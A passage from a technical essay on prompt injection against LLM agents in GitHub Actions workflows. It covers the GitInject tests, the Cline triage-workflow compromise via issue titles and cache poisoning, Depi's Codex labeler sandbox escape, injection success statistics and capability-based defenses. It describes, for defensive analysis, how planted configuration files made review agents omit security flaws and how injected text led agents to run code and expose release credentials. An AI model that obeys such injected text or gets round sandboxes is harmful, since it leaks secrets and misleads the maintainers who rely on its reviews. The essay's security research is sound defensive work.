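| The same three, and only trusted authors | 0 | 3 |

Stopping the checkout step from saving the token blocked three attacks and had no downside, so the researchers recommend it for every repository, with or without an agent. It could not protect the Gemini API key, which the agent's own software holds. Removing the agent's access to shell commands protected that key as well and blocked all four credential thefts, but the agent could no longer complete one ordinary task that needed the shell.

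Deleting the Markdown files blocked all six attacks that used a configuration file. It also hides legitimate documentation changes from the reviewer, and it would not remove instructions in any other format. With these three defenses in place, two attacks remained. One was the attack that runs up the owner's bill, which needs no tools because the owner pays as soon as the model reads the text. The other used the pull request's description to make the agent overlook a flaw.

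Running the agent only for authors on a trusted list blocked all nine attacks, but all nine came from people who were not on it. The filter protects the project by skipping strangers' pull requests, which many open-source projects want the agent to review. It also doesn't protect against a malicious configuration file that somebody merged earlier.

### Why a manipulated review survives tool restriction

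Four of the five attacks that still worked after the agent lost shell commands targeted its judgment. In the Claude version, a pull request added code to protect a website against forged requests. The code compared secret tokens in a way that could reveal them to an attacker who measured how long each comparison took. The pull request also added a `CLAUDE.md` file with instructions for the reviewer to ignore such comparisons because a separate security team checked them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 left the flaw out of their reviews, but Claude reported it in a run without the file.

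Restricting tools works when an attack needs an action that the agent's job does not require, such as searching the machine for a token. Here the agent reads the code and posts a review, as the maintainers intended, and the attack succeeds because of what the agent leaves out. The maintainers can't remove its ability to comment without giving up the review, and restricting which commands it may run doesn't prevent it from posting a misleading one.

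Removing the agent's power to merge doesn't make its review trustworthy either. GitInject counted all nine attacks as successful under that defense, because the agent could still leak a token or recommend bad code. The defense does stop the agent from merging the code on its own, so a human still has a chance to notice the flaw. But a maintainer who relies on the review may be less likely to look for one.

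A filter that skips pull requests containing only configuration files also fails, since the attacker can add a source code change. Deleting the configuration files blocks three of the four manipulated reviews, but not the one that uses the pull request description. That attack worked on Codex with GPT-4o mini and on Gemini CLI with the two Flash models, but failed on all three Claude models.

Maintainers could instead approve each run before the agent starts. Isbarov and colleagues left this option out of their comparison because the review would no longer be fully automatic. If a maintainer withholds approval, the agent never reads the attacker's text. But the agent has the same authority as before in any run the maintainer approves, so the maintainer has to spot malicious instructions before approving it.

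## Is a narrower workflow token enough?

Maintainers can already limit an LLM step without a capability system. GitHub lets them list a job's permissions in a few lines, make read-only access the default, and run the agent in a separate job from the steps that publish software. If these measures contain the damage, Hardy's remedy of capabilities may be more than is needed.

### The case for a narrower token

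The permission settings prevent a lot of harm. Moazen and colleagues rate each permission by what an attacker could do with it. They rate write access to a repository's contents as critical, because an attacker could put a backdoor in the code, and write access to issues as low risk, because it is mainly useful for spam and for deceiving people. In an old repository, the maintainers of the triage workflow can reduce their agent's access from critical to low risk by listing its permissions. GitHub enforces the list on its own servers, so it holds even if the model follows every instruction a stranger writes.

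Separate jobs add to this protection, because an agent that searches its machine will not find a publishing key that only the release job receives. Leaving out an unneeded permission can also stop an attack partway through. The first attack RyotaK found on Anthropic's triage workflow used the job's permission to request an identity token, and without that permission it could not have reached the repository's code this way.

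Many projects have not taken even the first of these steps. In *GitHub Actions security in Python packages*, Nesbitt (2026) treats a workflow as having excessive permissions if it does not list any. According to daily.dev's summary, the scan flagged 102,000 of 152,000 repositories. The number of overly powerful tokens is probably lower, because repositories created since February 2023 give such a workflow a read-only token by default. Nesbitt also considers a missing list harmless on its own. It becomes dangerous when an attacker has some other way to control the job, such as prompt injection.

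Moazen and colleagues cite a study by Koishybayev and colleagues, which found that 99.8% of workflows had read and write access instead of read-only access. That figure is out of date because it predates GitHub's change to the default.

### Granite and permissions for each step

When a workflow is split into separate jobs, the jobs have to pass data to each other explicitly. Moazen and colleagues think this is impractical for large projects that change often. Maintainers therefore tend to keep steps in one job, where they share permissions.

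In the activeadmin job, the step that lists changed files uses tj-actions/changed-files, a reusable third-party component called an action. In March 2025, an attacker compromised that action and made it print credentials in the logs of the workflows that used it. By one estimate, the attack affected more than 23,000 repositories. Such an action can obtain the workflow token even if the workflow never passes it, as seven of the nine actions the researchers modified did in their own attacks.

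Granite, the system Moazen and colleagues built, gives each step its own permissions. It is a modified runner, the program that carries out a job's steps, and works on machines that a project runs itself. When a step runs an action written in JavaScript, Granite replaces the language's networking functions with wrapped versions that send each request to be checked before it leaves the machine. Other actions bundle shell commands or further actions. Granite runs these in a container and sends their traffic through a proxy, a program between the step and the network.

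In both cases, a verifier infers the permission a request requires from its type and destination address, then compares that permission with the step's policy. If the compromised action tried to approve a pull request, which requires write access, the verifier would block the request because the policy allows only read access. It also blocks requests to GitHub that it cannot classify. Maintainers who don't know what a step needs can run Granite in a learning mode, which records the permissions each step uses.

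To measure how common this problem is, the researchers examined 12,916 jobs in 500 workflows from GitHub's most-starred repositories. They looked up the permissions each action needs in an existing database and combined them to estimate what each job should have. They called a job over-privileged if at least one step did not need the whole set. They found that 6,023 jobs, or 46.6%, were over-privileged, and the share rose to 97% among jobs with several steps in the database. The method assumes that maintainers grant exactly what each job needs, so even a perfect permissions list would leave the jobs counted here over-privileged. The researchers report that Granite can protect 52.7% of all the jobs examined.

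They also ran 55 jobs from popular repositories and found that 42 were over-privileged. On average, about six steps in each over-privileged job had write access, but only one needed it. The researchers then modified actions in ten jobs to misuse their permissions, for example by dismissing security alerts, and Granite blocked all ten attacks. They reported that Granite added an average of 3.67 seconds (55%) per action, with averages of 2.42 seconds (14%) for JavaScript actions and 4.92 seconds (94%) for composite actions, which bundle other commands. A few extra seconds would matter little in a job that already waits for a language model.

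Granite would help less with an LLM step than these results suggest. In the triage job, the agent is the step that needs write access to issues, so Granite would remove that access from the checkout step but not from the agent. Granite's policies also use GitHub's fourteen permission categories, so the agent could still edit every issue.

A more serious limit is that Moazen and colleagues designed Granite to defend against malicious actions that misuse the token. They exclude attacks in which someone runs their own code on the machine or steals credentials, and a prompt injection can do both if the agent has a shell. Once an attacker has copied the token to another computer, requests made with it no longer pass through Granite's proxy. Granite also controls only the workflow token, and the researchers leave other secrets to future work.

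### From Cline's triage job to its release credentials

Cline, the coding agent that appeared in the GitInject tests, is developed in a public GitHub repository. On December 21, 2025, its maintainers added a workflow in which Claude sorted new issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the workflow by opening an issue, and Claude could run shell commands. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the job's token could read the repository and write to issues. Both permissions are low risk on the scale Moazen and colleagues use. The only other secret directly exposed to the job was an Anthropic API key.

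The security researcher Adnan Khan found that a stranger could still reach the credentials for releasing Cline through this job. The route he describes passes authority along four times.

The first transfer gave the stranger control of the job's machine. The workflow copied each issue's title into Claude's prompt, so the stranger could use a title to instruct Claude to install some software first. If Claude obeyed, the stranger's code would run on the machine, and Claude would have no chance to inspect it.

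The second gave the stranger control of files in the shared cache. In a later request for comments, GitHub explained that it issues each job's cache credential independently of the permissions list. The instructions for GitHub's caching action, in a copy hosted by Libre-Chip, recommend that jobs using it set all their permissions to none, because the cache doesn't need the workflow token. Even if Cline's maintainers had removed every permission from the triage job, it could still have written to the cache.

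The narrow token did create one obstacle, because a job cannot overwrite a cache entry and Cline's token lacked permission to delete one. But GitHub deletes the least recently used entries when a repository's cache exceeds 10 GB. It used to do this once a day, but on November 20, 2025, a month before Cline added its workflow, it began deleting them immediately. An attacker could therefore push out the legitimate entries and replace them within one run.

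The third transfer reached the release credentials through cache poisoning, which means altering shared files so that a more privileged workflow will load them. Another workflow published a preview version of Cline every night and loaded software libraries from the same cache. If an attacker had replaced those libraries, the attacker's code would run in a job that held publishing tokens for npm, the public index of JavaScript packages, and for two marketplaces for code editor extensions.

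The last transfer was from the preview version to the product itself. Cline's production workflow didn't load files from the cache, and releases through it needed a maintainer's approval. But both marketplaces tie a token to the publisher rather than to a single extension, and Cline used the same npm package for previews and full releases. So anyone who stole the preview tokens could publish an update to the real product, which Cline said had five million installs.

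Khan had described this kind of movement between workflows two years earlier. While building a tool to find vulnerable workflows, he had dismissed workflows that ran a stranger's code with a read-only token and no secrets as false alarms. In *The Monsters in Your Build Cache* (2024), he explains that the cache made some of them exploitable. He later found such a workflow in Angular, a widely used web framework, and described it in *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular*.

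### What Khan demonstrated and what the attacker did

Khan tested only the first transfer in Cline's case, using a copy of the repository and his own API key. Claude Opus 4.5 ran his code in every attempt. He says he did no overt testing on Cline's own repository, according to a statement reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. He worked out the remaining transfers from Cline's workflow files and from Cacheract, a cache-poisoning tool he had already used in other disclosures.

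Khan reported the flaw to Cline on January 1, 2026, and tried three more times to reach the company before publishing his findings on February 9. By then, somebody else had already used the idea. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, searched a public archive of GitHub activity and recovered an issue that an unknown account had opened in Cline's repository on January 28. The issue's title closely resembled the ones Khan had tried in his copy, which had been public. The account closed the issue about five minutes later and changed the title to "user error".

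Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes of Khan's publication and began replacing its credentials. It replaced both marketplace tokens, but for npm it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. Staff checked npm's page of organization tokens, which showed no active tokens because it did not list the exposed one. On February 10, an anonymous person emailed Khan and claimed to hold working credentials for npm and for OpenVSX, one of the two marketplaces. Khan passed the warning on to Cline, which answered the next day that it had revoked everything.

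Early on February 17, someone used the npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The only change from the previous version was that installing it also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. About eight hours later, Cline published a clean version and revoked the right token. Bargury thinks the culprit was a bug hunter making a point, partly because the same account had been probing a repository that another company had set up for bug hunters.

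The evidence about the attacker's route is good but incomplete. Cline confirms that the release used the token it had failed to revoke. Between January 31 and February 3, its nightly release workflow also failed in a way that Khan recognizes as a trace of Cacheract. But the files the attacker's issue pointed to are gone, and neither Khan nor Bargury presents a record of the token leaving the release job. In its post-mortem, Cline writes only that an attacker "could" take the route through the cache. This gap matters little for judging the narrower token, because the restricted token did not close the route, which Cline agrees existed.

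After stealing the npm token, the attacker no longer needed the agent or the cache, because the token worked for anyone who had a copy until Cline revoked it. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Cline then updated its npm publishing to support identity tokens, which a job requests when it needs them. This removes the need for a stored publishing token, but whoever controls a job with the right permission can still request an identity token.

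### The Codex issue labeler

A second disclosure, published in November 2026 by Worty and Madder of the security company Depi, describes how an attacker might do that. The target was the repository of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, where a workflow used Codex to suggest labels for new issues. Any user could start the workflow, which put the text of the issue directly into the prompt.

Antipov (2026) describes the stages of the attack in a Russian news report, *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента*. The issue's text made the agent run commands inside a sandbox. The researchers then escaped the sandbox and read the workflow token and the cache credential from the runner's memory. OpenAI had kept both out of the agent's environment, but they were still on the same machine. With these credentials, an attacker could poison the cache for a workflow with greater authority that built and tested Codex.

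The attacker would use that authority to create a fake Codex release. A maintainer who noticed the fake would presumably delete it, and the deletion would start a workflow that the attacker had prepared. That workflow could request an identity token, which npm would accept as proof that the workflow was allowed to publish the official Codex package. The maintainer would also be a confused deputy, because routine cleanup would trigger the attacker's workflow.

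Worty and Madder say they gained control of OpenAI's publishing pipeline, but Antipov's account supports a weaker conclusion. Depi ran commands and extracted tokens in its own test setup, but did not show that it could publish a malicious version of Codex. It tested the escape with a sandbox setting that let the agent write files, whereas OpenAI's public workflow used a read-only setting. GitHub had also restricted the cache in June, so poisoning it would depend on what access the workflow had. The disclosure is good evidence that hiding a credential from an agent doesn't remove it from the agent's machine, but weaker evidence that a stranger could have released a malicious Codex.

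OpenAI responded by replacing the agent with a direct call to a model that has no tools for running commands, rather than by narrowing the token further. A stranger may still be able to get the model to suggest the wrong label, but the model can no longer search the machine for credentials.

### Channels that the token does not control

A narrower token is worth having but not enough. It limits an agent's permission, but the harm depends on the agent's authority, which Miller and Shapiro use to mean every effect it can cause. Cline's permissions list was accurate, but it did not show that the triage agent might be able to publish software. To learn that, a maintainer would have had to read the nightly workflow, know how GitHub shares its cache, and check how two marketplaces and npm limit their tokens.

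GitHub has since closed much of the cache route. Under its June 2026 restriction, Cline's triage job would get a read-only cache credential. A job with this credential that tries to save files to the cache logs a warning and continues without saving them. In *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions*, GitHub says attackers commonly used the cache route to turn a minor vulnerability into the theft of release credentials. Two months before the restriction, in *GitHub Actions is the weakest link*, Nesbitt (2026) had listed the shared cache among the features that recurred in recent attacks and had seen no sign that any of them would go away.

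An agent that reads strangers' issues every night could still poison the cache, because GitHub still lets scheduled jobs write to it. GitHub has proposed a setting that would let maintainers choose write, read or no cache access for each workflow or job. Maintainers could then prevent this attack by denying the agent's job write access.

Maintainers can also protect the release workflow. OWASP's *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* advises them to turn off caching in workflows that publish software, and Cline did this after the disclosure. This slows builds, but the release job no longer relies on files that another job may have written to the cache. Nesbitt's scan of Python projects flagged a risk of cache poisoning in about 15,000 repositories, although it linked only two published compromises to that cause.

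Jobs often exchange files, and if a release job runs or packages a file that the agent's job produced, the agent can influence the release without permission to publish. Maintainers also have to stop the agent from starting more privileged workflows, keep other jobs' secrets off its machine and restrict its network access.

Credentials can also grant more access than their names suggest. Cline's nightly tokens appeared to be for previews, but they could publish the product. Khan recommends publishing previews under a separate package name and publisher account, so that a token stolen from the nightly job could release only a preview.

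## What changes when the deputy is a language model?

A separate account for previews limits the damage an agent can do after following a stranger's instructions. Hardy wanted capabilities to do more than that and remove the compiler's confusion altogether. Whether they can do the same for a language model depends on how closely prompt injection resembles the Tymshare incident.

### Is prompt injection a confused deputy problem?

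Researchers disagree on this. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, define the two attacks separately. They write R for the set of permissions, so (a, b) ∈ R means that a may access b. An agent is a confused deputy when it accesses a resource for which

(user, resource) ∉ R but (agent, resource) ∈ R.

The "user" is the authenticated person who started the task. In the paper's example, an employee asks for everyone's salaries, and the agent fetches them from a personnel database that the employee isn't allowed to open. The paper defines indirect prompt injection, where the instructions come from content the agent reads, by two different conditions: the agent follows an unauthenticated source, and the resulting action doesn't serve the user's task.

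The Tymshare incident fits their definition of a confused deputy exactly. The user who started the compiler had no right to write to BILL, but the compiler did. Attacks on a triage agent fit less well. Suppose a maintainer runs the agent on a stranger's issue, and the issue's text leads the agent to edit a different issue. The maintainer started the task and may edit every issue, so the formal condition fails, even though the stranger has caused an edit they had no right to make. RyotaK's attack through a maintainer's issue had this form.

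The stranger's attack does not meet the condition, because the condition compares the agent's rights with those of the person who started the task. The attack would meet it if the comparison were with the rights of whoever wrote the text that determined the action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) takes this wider view and treats prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which the agent follows untrusted content using the user's authority. The wider view is more useful for CI because the person who gains access is often not the person who started the job.

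Even on the wider view, prompt injection and the confused deputy problem only overlap. A stranger could openly ask the triage agent to close somebody else's issue as a duplicate. If the agent agreed, it would be a confused deputy, even though the request contained no trick. Conversely, the manipulated reviews in GitInject were clearly injections, but the agent only posted a comment, which strangers can usually do on a public repository anyway. The attacker exploited the maintainers' trust in the reviewer, which no list of access rights covers.

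Maintainers also can't simply tell the agent to ignore instructions from strangers. Siu and colleagues give the example of a cooking agent that reads "bake at 350°F" on a website. The agent should follow the instruction even though the website is an unauthenticated source, because baking serves the user's task. An issue that reports a crash on Windows should likewise lead the triage agent to add the Windows label. Someone has to judge, for each action, whether the text influenced the agent legitimately. Siu and colleagues assign this judgment to "oracle functions", which specify what a perfect defense would need to know, including which inputs led to each action, but they don't claim that anyone can build them. With Hardy's compiler, a programmer could make that judgment by reading the code that opened the file.

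### Hardy's remedy needs a reliable deputy

Surapani and colleagues list three differences between an agent and the operating-system case. The agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on its prompt. Authority is spread across people, operators, agents and services. The attacker's request arrives inside a document, an email or a tool's output, whereas the compiler's user made an explicit request.

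The spread of authority makes attacks harder to trace, as with Cline's release credentials, but long chains of ordinary programs have the same problem. Because requests can be hidden in content, anyone who can write something the agent reads is a possible attacker. Hardy's remedy still works despite both of these changes, but the model's probabilistic decisions defeat it at least in part.

Capabilities let the compiler's programmers choose which right each kind of output uses, and the code carries out that choice the same way on every run. A user cannot make the debugging code write to the statistics file by picking a particular file.

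Suppose maintainers give the triage agent two narrow capabilities. With one, it can read a single private security report to check whether a new issue describes the same bug. With the other, it can comment on the new issue. A stranger could write text that persuades the agent to copy the private report into the public comment. The agent would leak the report without forging a reference or using ambient authority, and both capabilities would work as designed.

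Part of Hardy's protection still holds. If the platform checks every reference, no wording in an issue can give the agent access to a third resource. But the maintainers lose the assurance that the agent will use each capability for its intended purpose. The compiler's code provided that assurance, whereas in an LLM step it depends on how the model responds to the text it reads.

A strict capability discipline prevents untrusted content from making an agent use authority it doesn't hold, but the agent can still be tricked into misusing the capabilities it does hold. Surapani and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that "the confused deputy cannot arise" under this discipline because untrusted content has no channel through which to borrow unrelated authority. Miller, Yee and Shapiro had already described a conventional program that stays confused despite having capabilities, because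 it tries all of them until one works.

David C draws a similar distinction in a comparison with SQL injection, arguing that developers can fix a classical confused deputy but can only reduce the risk from a language model. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an ordinary form field. Developers can prevent this with parameterized queries, which keep the user's data separate so that the database never treats it as a command. A language model can't enforce that separation because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. Providers can train a model to favor instructions over anything in the data, but training can't guarantee that it always will.

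Ordinary code can be unreliable too. Hardy's programmers could have mixed up the two capabilities by mistake, but a programmer who finds that mistake can correct it for every input at once. When a provider trains a model against an attack, the attack works less often, but nobody can list the inputs that still succeed. The risk of an LLM step therefore depends on how often the model fails and how much harm each failure can do.

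### From one attempt to a thousand issues

If each attack succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model follows the instructions in one malicious issue out of every thousand, the chance that at least one of 1,000 malicious issues succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If only ten of a project's thousand issues are malicious, the chance is about 1%. But opening an issue is free, so an attacker has a lot of control over the number of malicious issues.

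Published figures show that real attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for strong attacks in a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security company that runs contests and tests for AI models. VentureBeat gives rates for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards. The table compares both sets of rates with the formula's predictions, which are based on the success rate of a single attempt.

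| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |

Repetition helped the attacker a great deal, but less than the formula predicts, probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others. If nine of ten workflows resist every attack and 1% of attacks succeed against the tenth, the average success rate is 0.1%, as before. After 1,000 attempts on each, an attacker will almost certainly have broken into the tenth, so 10% of the workflows fall instead of the 63% the formula predicts. However, the maintainers of the vulnerable workflow cannot easily tell that it is the vulnerable one.

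Dependence between attempts can also help attackers, because a text that has worked once will often work again. GitInject's attacks on GitHub succeeded either every time or never against a given model. Attackers can search for a text that works in a private copy of the repository and then use it on the real one, where the first attempt may be almost certain to succeed. The same text may also work on other projects that use the same model and a similar workflow, so many of them could be compromised in the same week.

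### The case for better models

Providers have made considerable progress recently, and perhaps they will reduce p so far that none of this matters. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that Gray Swan held in late 2025, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Fifteen of the 41 scenarios involved coding agents, some of which were reviewing pull requests, and the attacker's text appeared in places such as comments, configuration files and pull request descriptions. Attacks on coding agents had the lowest success rate, 2.5% across all models.

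Newer models resist prompt injection better. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. Claude Opus 5 beat that result the following month. According to The Decoder, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 2.6% against Mythos 5 and 5.5% against the older Opus 4.8. When Opus 5 operated a web browser with Anthropic's software, attacks failed in all 129 test scenarios. In September, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model on the external injection benchmark.

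Digital Applied (2026) cites a coding-agent result from the system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model. In tests that allowed 200 attempts per scenario, attacks that adapted to the model's responses succeeded at a rate of 0.41%, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8.

Providers also add defenses around the model. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted in ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*, says the attack success rate falls to "~0" when Opus 5's training is combined with injection detectors and Claude Code's Auto Mode. If that holds up in use, a small project might reasonably decide that a capability system isn't worth building.

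A robust model can also protect against manipulated reviews, which restricting authority cannot prevent. Only a model or human reviewer that recognizes the manipulation will report the flaw the attacker wanted hidden.

### Attackers who adapt

An attack success rate of 0% is weaker evidence than it looks. If an attack fails in all of N independent trials, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate extends to about 3/N. Counting each of the 129 browser scenarios as one trial, the true rate could be as high as 2.3%. This estimate also assumes that the scenarios are a fair sample of what attackers will try, but attackers choose their methods after seeing the defense. Dziemian and colleagues cite 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past defenses with reported attack success rates of 0%.

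Results also don't carry over well from one setting to another. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment, but on a graphical interface attackers eventually succeeded in 78.6% of cases, and still in 57.1% with extra safeguards.

A newer version of a model is not always more robust, either. The blogger cozypet points out that, without added safeguards, Opus 4.8 was easier to inject than Opus 4.7. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between general ability and resistance across the competition's models. A model's family and training seemed to matter more. Maintainers who upgrade to a more capable model, or switch to a cheaper one, may therefore change p without knowing whether it rises or falls.

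Participants in the competition could see how the agent responded and revise their text before submitting it. The number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. Only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but someone eventually succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios included in the final results.

A few skilled people accounted for a disproportionate share of the successes. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. When the researchers reran a sample of successful attacks, those that had first worked on a Claude or GPT model worked on that model again at least half the time. The 44 sampled attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks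 that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5.

Dziemian and colleagues warn that their rates are an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn with the agent, because participants could read the conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers usually know less, but in CI they often have the same advantage. A public repository shows everyone its workflow file, generally including the prompt and the permitted tools, and anybody can run a copy. Khan's attack succeeded every time in his copy of Cline's repository against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the competition.

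The competition was in one respect harder than attacking a workflow, because an attack normally counted only if the agent's final answer gave no sign of it. A thief who wants an API key doesn't need that secrecy. The more robust models, such as Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, carried out the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts, which is higher than their headline rates. On the other hand, most of the models ran with step-by-step reasoning turned off. Kimi K2, the only model tested both ways, gave in to 30% of the sampled attacks with reasoning on and 35% with it off.

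None of this directly refutes Cherny's "~0", which describes a newer model with several defenses around it. Gray Swan is running a test closer to those conditions. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, and then opened a three-week public bounty for injections against production agents, including the software around the model.

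### When a low failure rate is good enough

A failure rate is of little use without knowing how much harm one failure can cause. David C advises planning for the worst case as if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. Surapani and colleagues likewise argue that the severity of an injection depends on the authority available to the agent at that moment, regardless of how sophisticated the injected text is. They note that the field has no standard benchmark that scores defenses by severity. The usual benchmarks count how often the model follows injected instructions, so a wrong label and a stolen release key can each count as one successful attack.

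With the same 1,000 malicious issues and p at 0.1%, an agent that can only label the issue it is reading should produce about one wrong label, which a maintainer can correct in seconds. If the agent can reach release credentials and a theft would cost $1 million, the 63% chance of at least one theft means an expected loss of about $632,000. A model ten times as resistant would greatly improve this, lowering the chance to 9.5% and the expected loss to about $95,000. Taking the credentials out of the agent's reach would do far more, and it would work with any model. These figures assume independent attempts, so the risk could be much higher if an attacker has tested the malicious text beforehand.

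A project can also start the calculation from the risk it is willing to accept. To keep the chance of a theft below 1% over 1,000 independent attempts, p would have to be about one in 100,000. Demonstrating a rate that low with 95% confidence would take around 300,000 failed attacks in a row, more than all the attacks attempted in the competition against all 13 models combined. Even then, the result would apply only to attacks like the ones in the test.

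A low failure rate is good enough when a mistake does little harm, is easy to notice and can be undone. The labeling agent meets this standard with current models, and would probably still meet it with a failure rate of several percent. An agent that also posts comments is harder to judge, because a stranger could get it to publish a malicious link under the project's name. Projects that delete such comments quickly may accept that risk. A low failure rate is not enough for an agent that can read private code or publish a release, because nobody can recall a leaked secret or be sure of reaching everyone who installed a bad package. Surapani and colleagues likewise argue that a residual failure rate of a few percent may be acceptable for the quality of an agent's text but not for irreversible actions, because the attacker can try again.

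Maintainers can tolerate a somewhat higher attack success rate if attackers get few attempts and somebody notices the failures. David C recommends logging the agent's tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several tries and the failed calls may give them away. Logging helps most when the attacker has to experiment on the real system. An attacker who has perfected the injected text on a copy of a public workflow may leave no failed calls in the log.

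## How would capabilities be applied to an LLM step?

A labeling agent is low-risk only if labeling is all it can do. Suppose a stranger opens issue 812 in a public repository, and the maintainers want an agent to label it `bug`, `docs` or `question`. On GitHub, they would usually give the job a token with `issues: write`. A capability for the same task would let the agent add one of the three labels to issue 812, once, within ten minutes.

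Even if the stranger's text takes complete control of the agent, an agent with the capability can only give the issue one of the three labels or leave it unlabeled. At worst, a maintainer has to correct a label.

The token allows far more outcomes. If the repository has 1,000 issues and the agent only adds and removes these three labels, each issue can end up with any of eight combinations, which makes 8¹⁰⁰⁰ outcomes. The token also lets the agent close issues, rewrite them and post comments. Free text is the greater danger because the agent can publish a secret in it, as Google's Gemini agent did in Aikido's test. A choice among four outcomes carries two bits of information, far too little for an API key.

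The capability lets the agent add at most one label from a list of three, so there are four possible outcomes, including adding none. If the agent could use the capability repeatedly, it could add any combination of the three labels, and there would be eight outcomes. If it could choose any label in the repository, it might choose one that another workflow treats as approval for a release. The maintainers still have to check that the three labels on the list are harmless.

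### Building the capability

Maintainers can build this capability with a proxy, a small program between the agent and GitHub that contains no language model. The proxy has to fix the agent's authority before the agent reads any untrusted text. It takes the issue number from the event that started the job. GitHub assigns this number, so the stranger can't choose it. The proxy also passes the agent the issue's title and body from the event, but doesn't use them to set the agent's limits because the stranger wrote them. It takes the list of labels from a file on the default branch, which strangers can't change.

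In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) gives a strict version of this rule, in which no part of the policy may come from a model's output, directly or indirectly, even if the policy is written long before the agent runs. Otherwise, an injection that corrupts the agent's request could also corrupt the limits on that request.

The proxy keeps the GitHub token in its own process and makes requests on the agent's behalf. Noyan argues in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that an agent can't misuse a credential that isn't in its context, however cleverly it reasons. But a separate process on the same machine may not provide enough isolation, as Depi's attack on the Codex issue labeler showed. It is safer to run the proxy in another job or on another machine, as GitHub does with its staged writes. The model provider's API key needs the same protection.

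The agent gets a single function, `add_label(label)`, which accepts one of three labels. The proxy has already set the issue number to 812 and the function has no parameter for changing it, so the agent cannot use the function to label any other issue. This follows Hardy's remedy by combining the reference to the issue with the right to label it.

The agent does not need a function for reading the issue either, since the proxy can supply the text as it stood when the event occurred. That would also have stopped RyotaK's attack on Anthropic's workflow, in which the attacker rewrote a maintainer's issue before Claude fetched it.

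The agent's reference to the function can be a secret string or an open connection to the proxy, which works like a Unix file descriptor. The connection is better because anyone who copies the string can use it. But even if the agent published the string, whoever found it could only add one label to issue 812 before the ten minutes ran out.

To enforce expiry and single use, the proxy keeps a record of the issue, the permitted labels, the deadline and whether the agent has used the capability. When a request arrives, the proxy checks the record, marks the capability as used and then contacts GitHub. If it waited for GitHub's reply before marking the record, an agent could send several requests at once and get them all through. But marking it first means that a network failure can use up the capability and leave the issue unlabeled. To revoke the capability, the proxy deletes the record, much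 as the owner of Redell's forwarder turns off the forwarding.

*CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorizing each call correctly from limiting the authority that remains afterward. A token that passes every check during a job can still be dangerous if it works after the job's task is done.

### One context for each requester

Suppose the maintainers save money by having one agent label 50 issues every night. The agent holds one capability per issue and reads all 50 texts. A malicious passage in issue 812 can make it mislabel the other 49, even though every capability is narrow and the proxy works correctly. The same risk arises if a maintainer asks the agent to close an old issue while a stranger's text is in its context. The model chooses which capability to use, and the stranger's text can influence that choice. Each requester therefore needs a fresh agent context that contains only the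 capabilities for that request.

An experiment with coding agents shows how much this kind of separation can matter. In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) had four agents repair small Python projects together. One coordinated the work, one ran the tests, one edited the code and one checked the result. The researchers hid a request for an unneeded action in five places, including the project's documentation and the output of its tests. They ran five repair tasks three times for each hiding place, for a total of 75 runs under each of four sets of rules.

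| Rules for the agents | Attacks that succeeded (of 75) | Repairs completed (of 75) |
|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 | 72 |
| Fixed list of forbidden files and commands | 46 | 70 |
| One policy for the task, shared by all four agents | 33 | 68 |
| Separate permissions for each agent (CapScope) | 3 | 68 |

The fixed list hardly helped because the attacks relied on ordinary actions, such as writing to a project file. The shared policy had to allow source code edits for the repair to be possible, so the agent that read the poisoned test output could also edit the code. CapScope, the paper's own system, gave that permission only to the agent that needed it. The model still attempted the malicious action in 34 of the 75 runs, but CapScope blocked nearly all of those attempts.

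The agents in this experiment had different roles, whereas the nightly labeler serves different requesters, but the protection works the same way. In CapScope, the model still names files as text and the software checks each name against the agent's permissions, so Bouras and colleagues don't call it a strict capability system. They tested one inexpensive model on five small tasks. The average run took 316 seconds instead of 145, partly because the model kept retrying blocked actions.

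### What GitHub can enforce without a proxy

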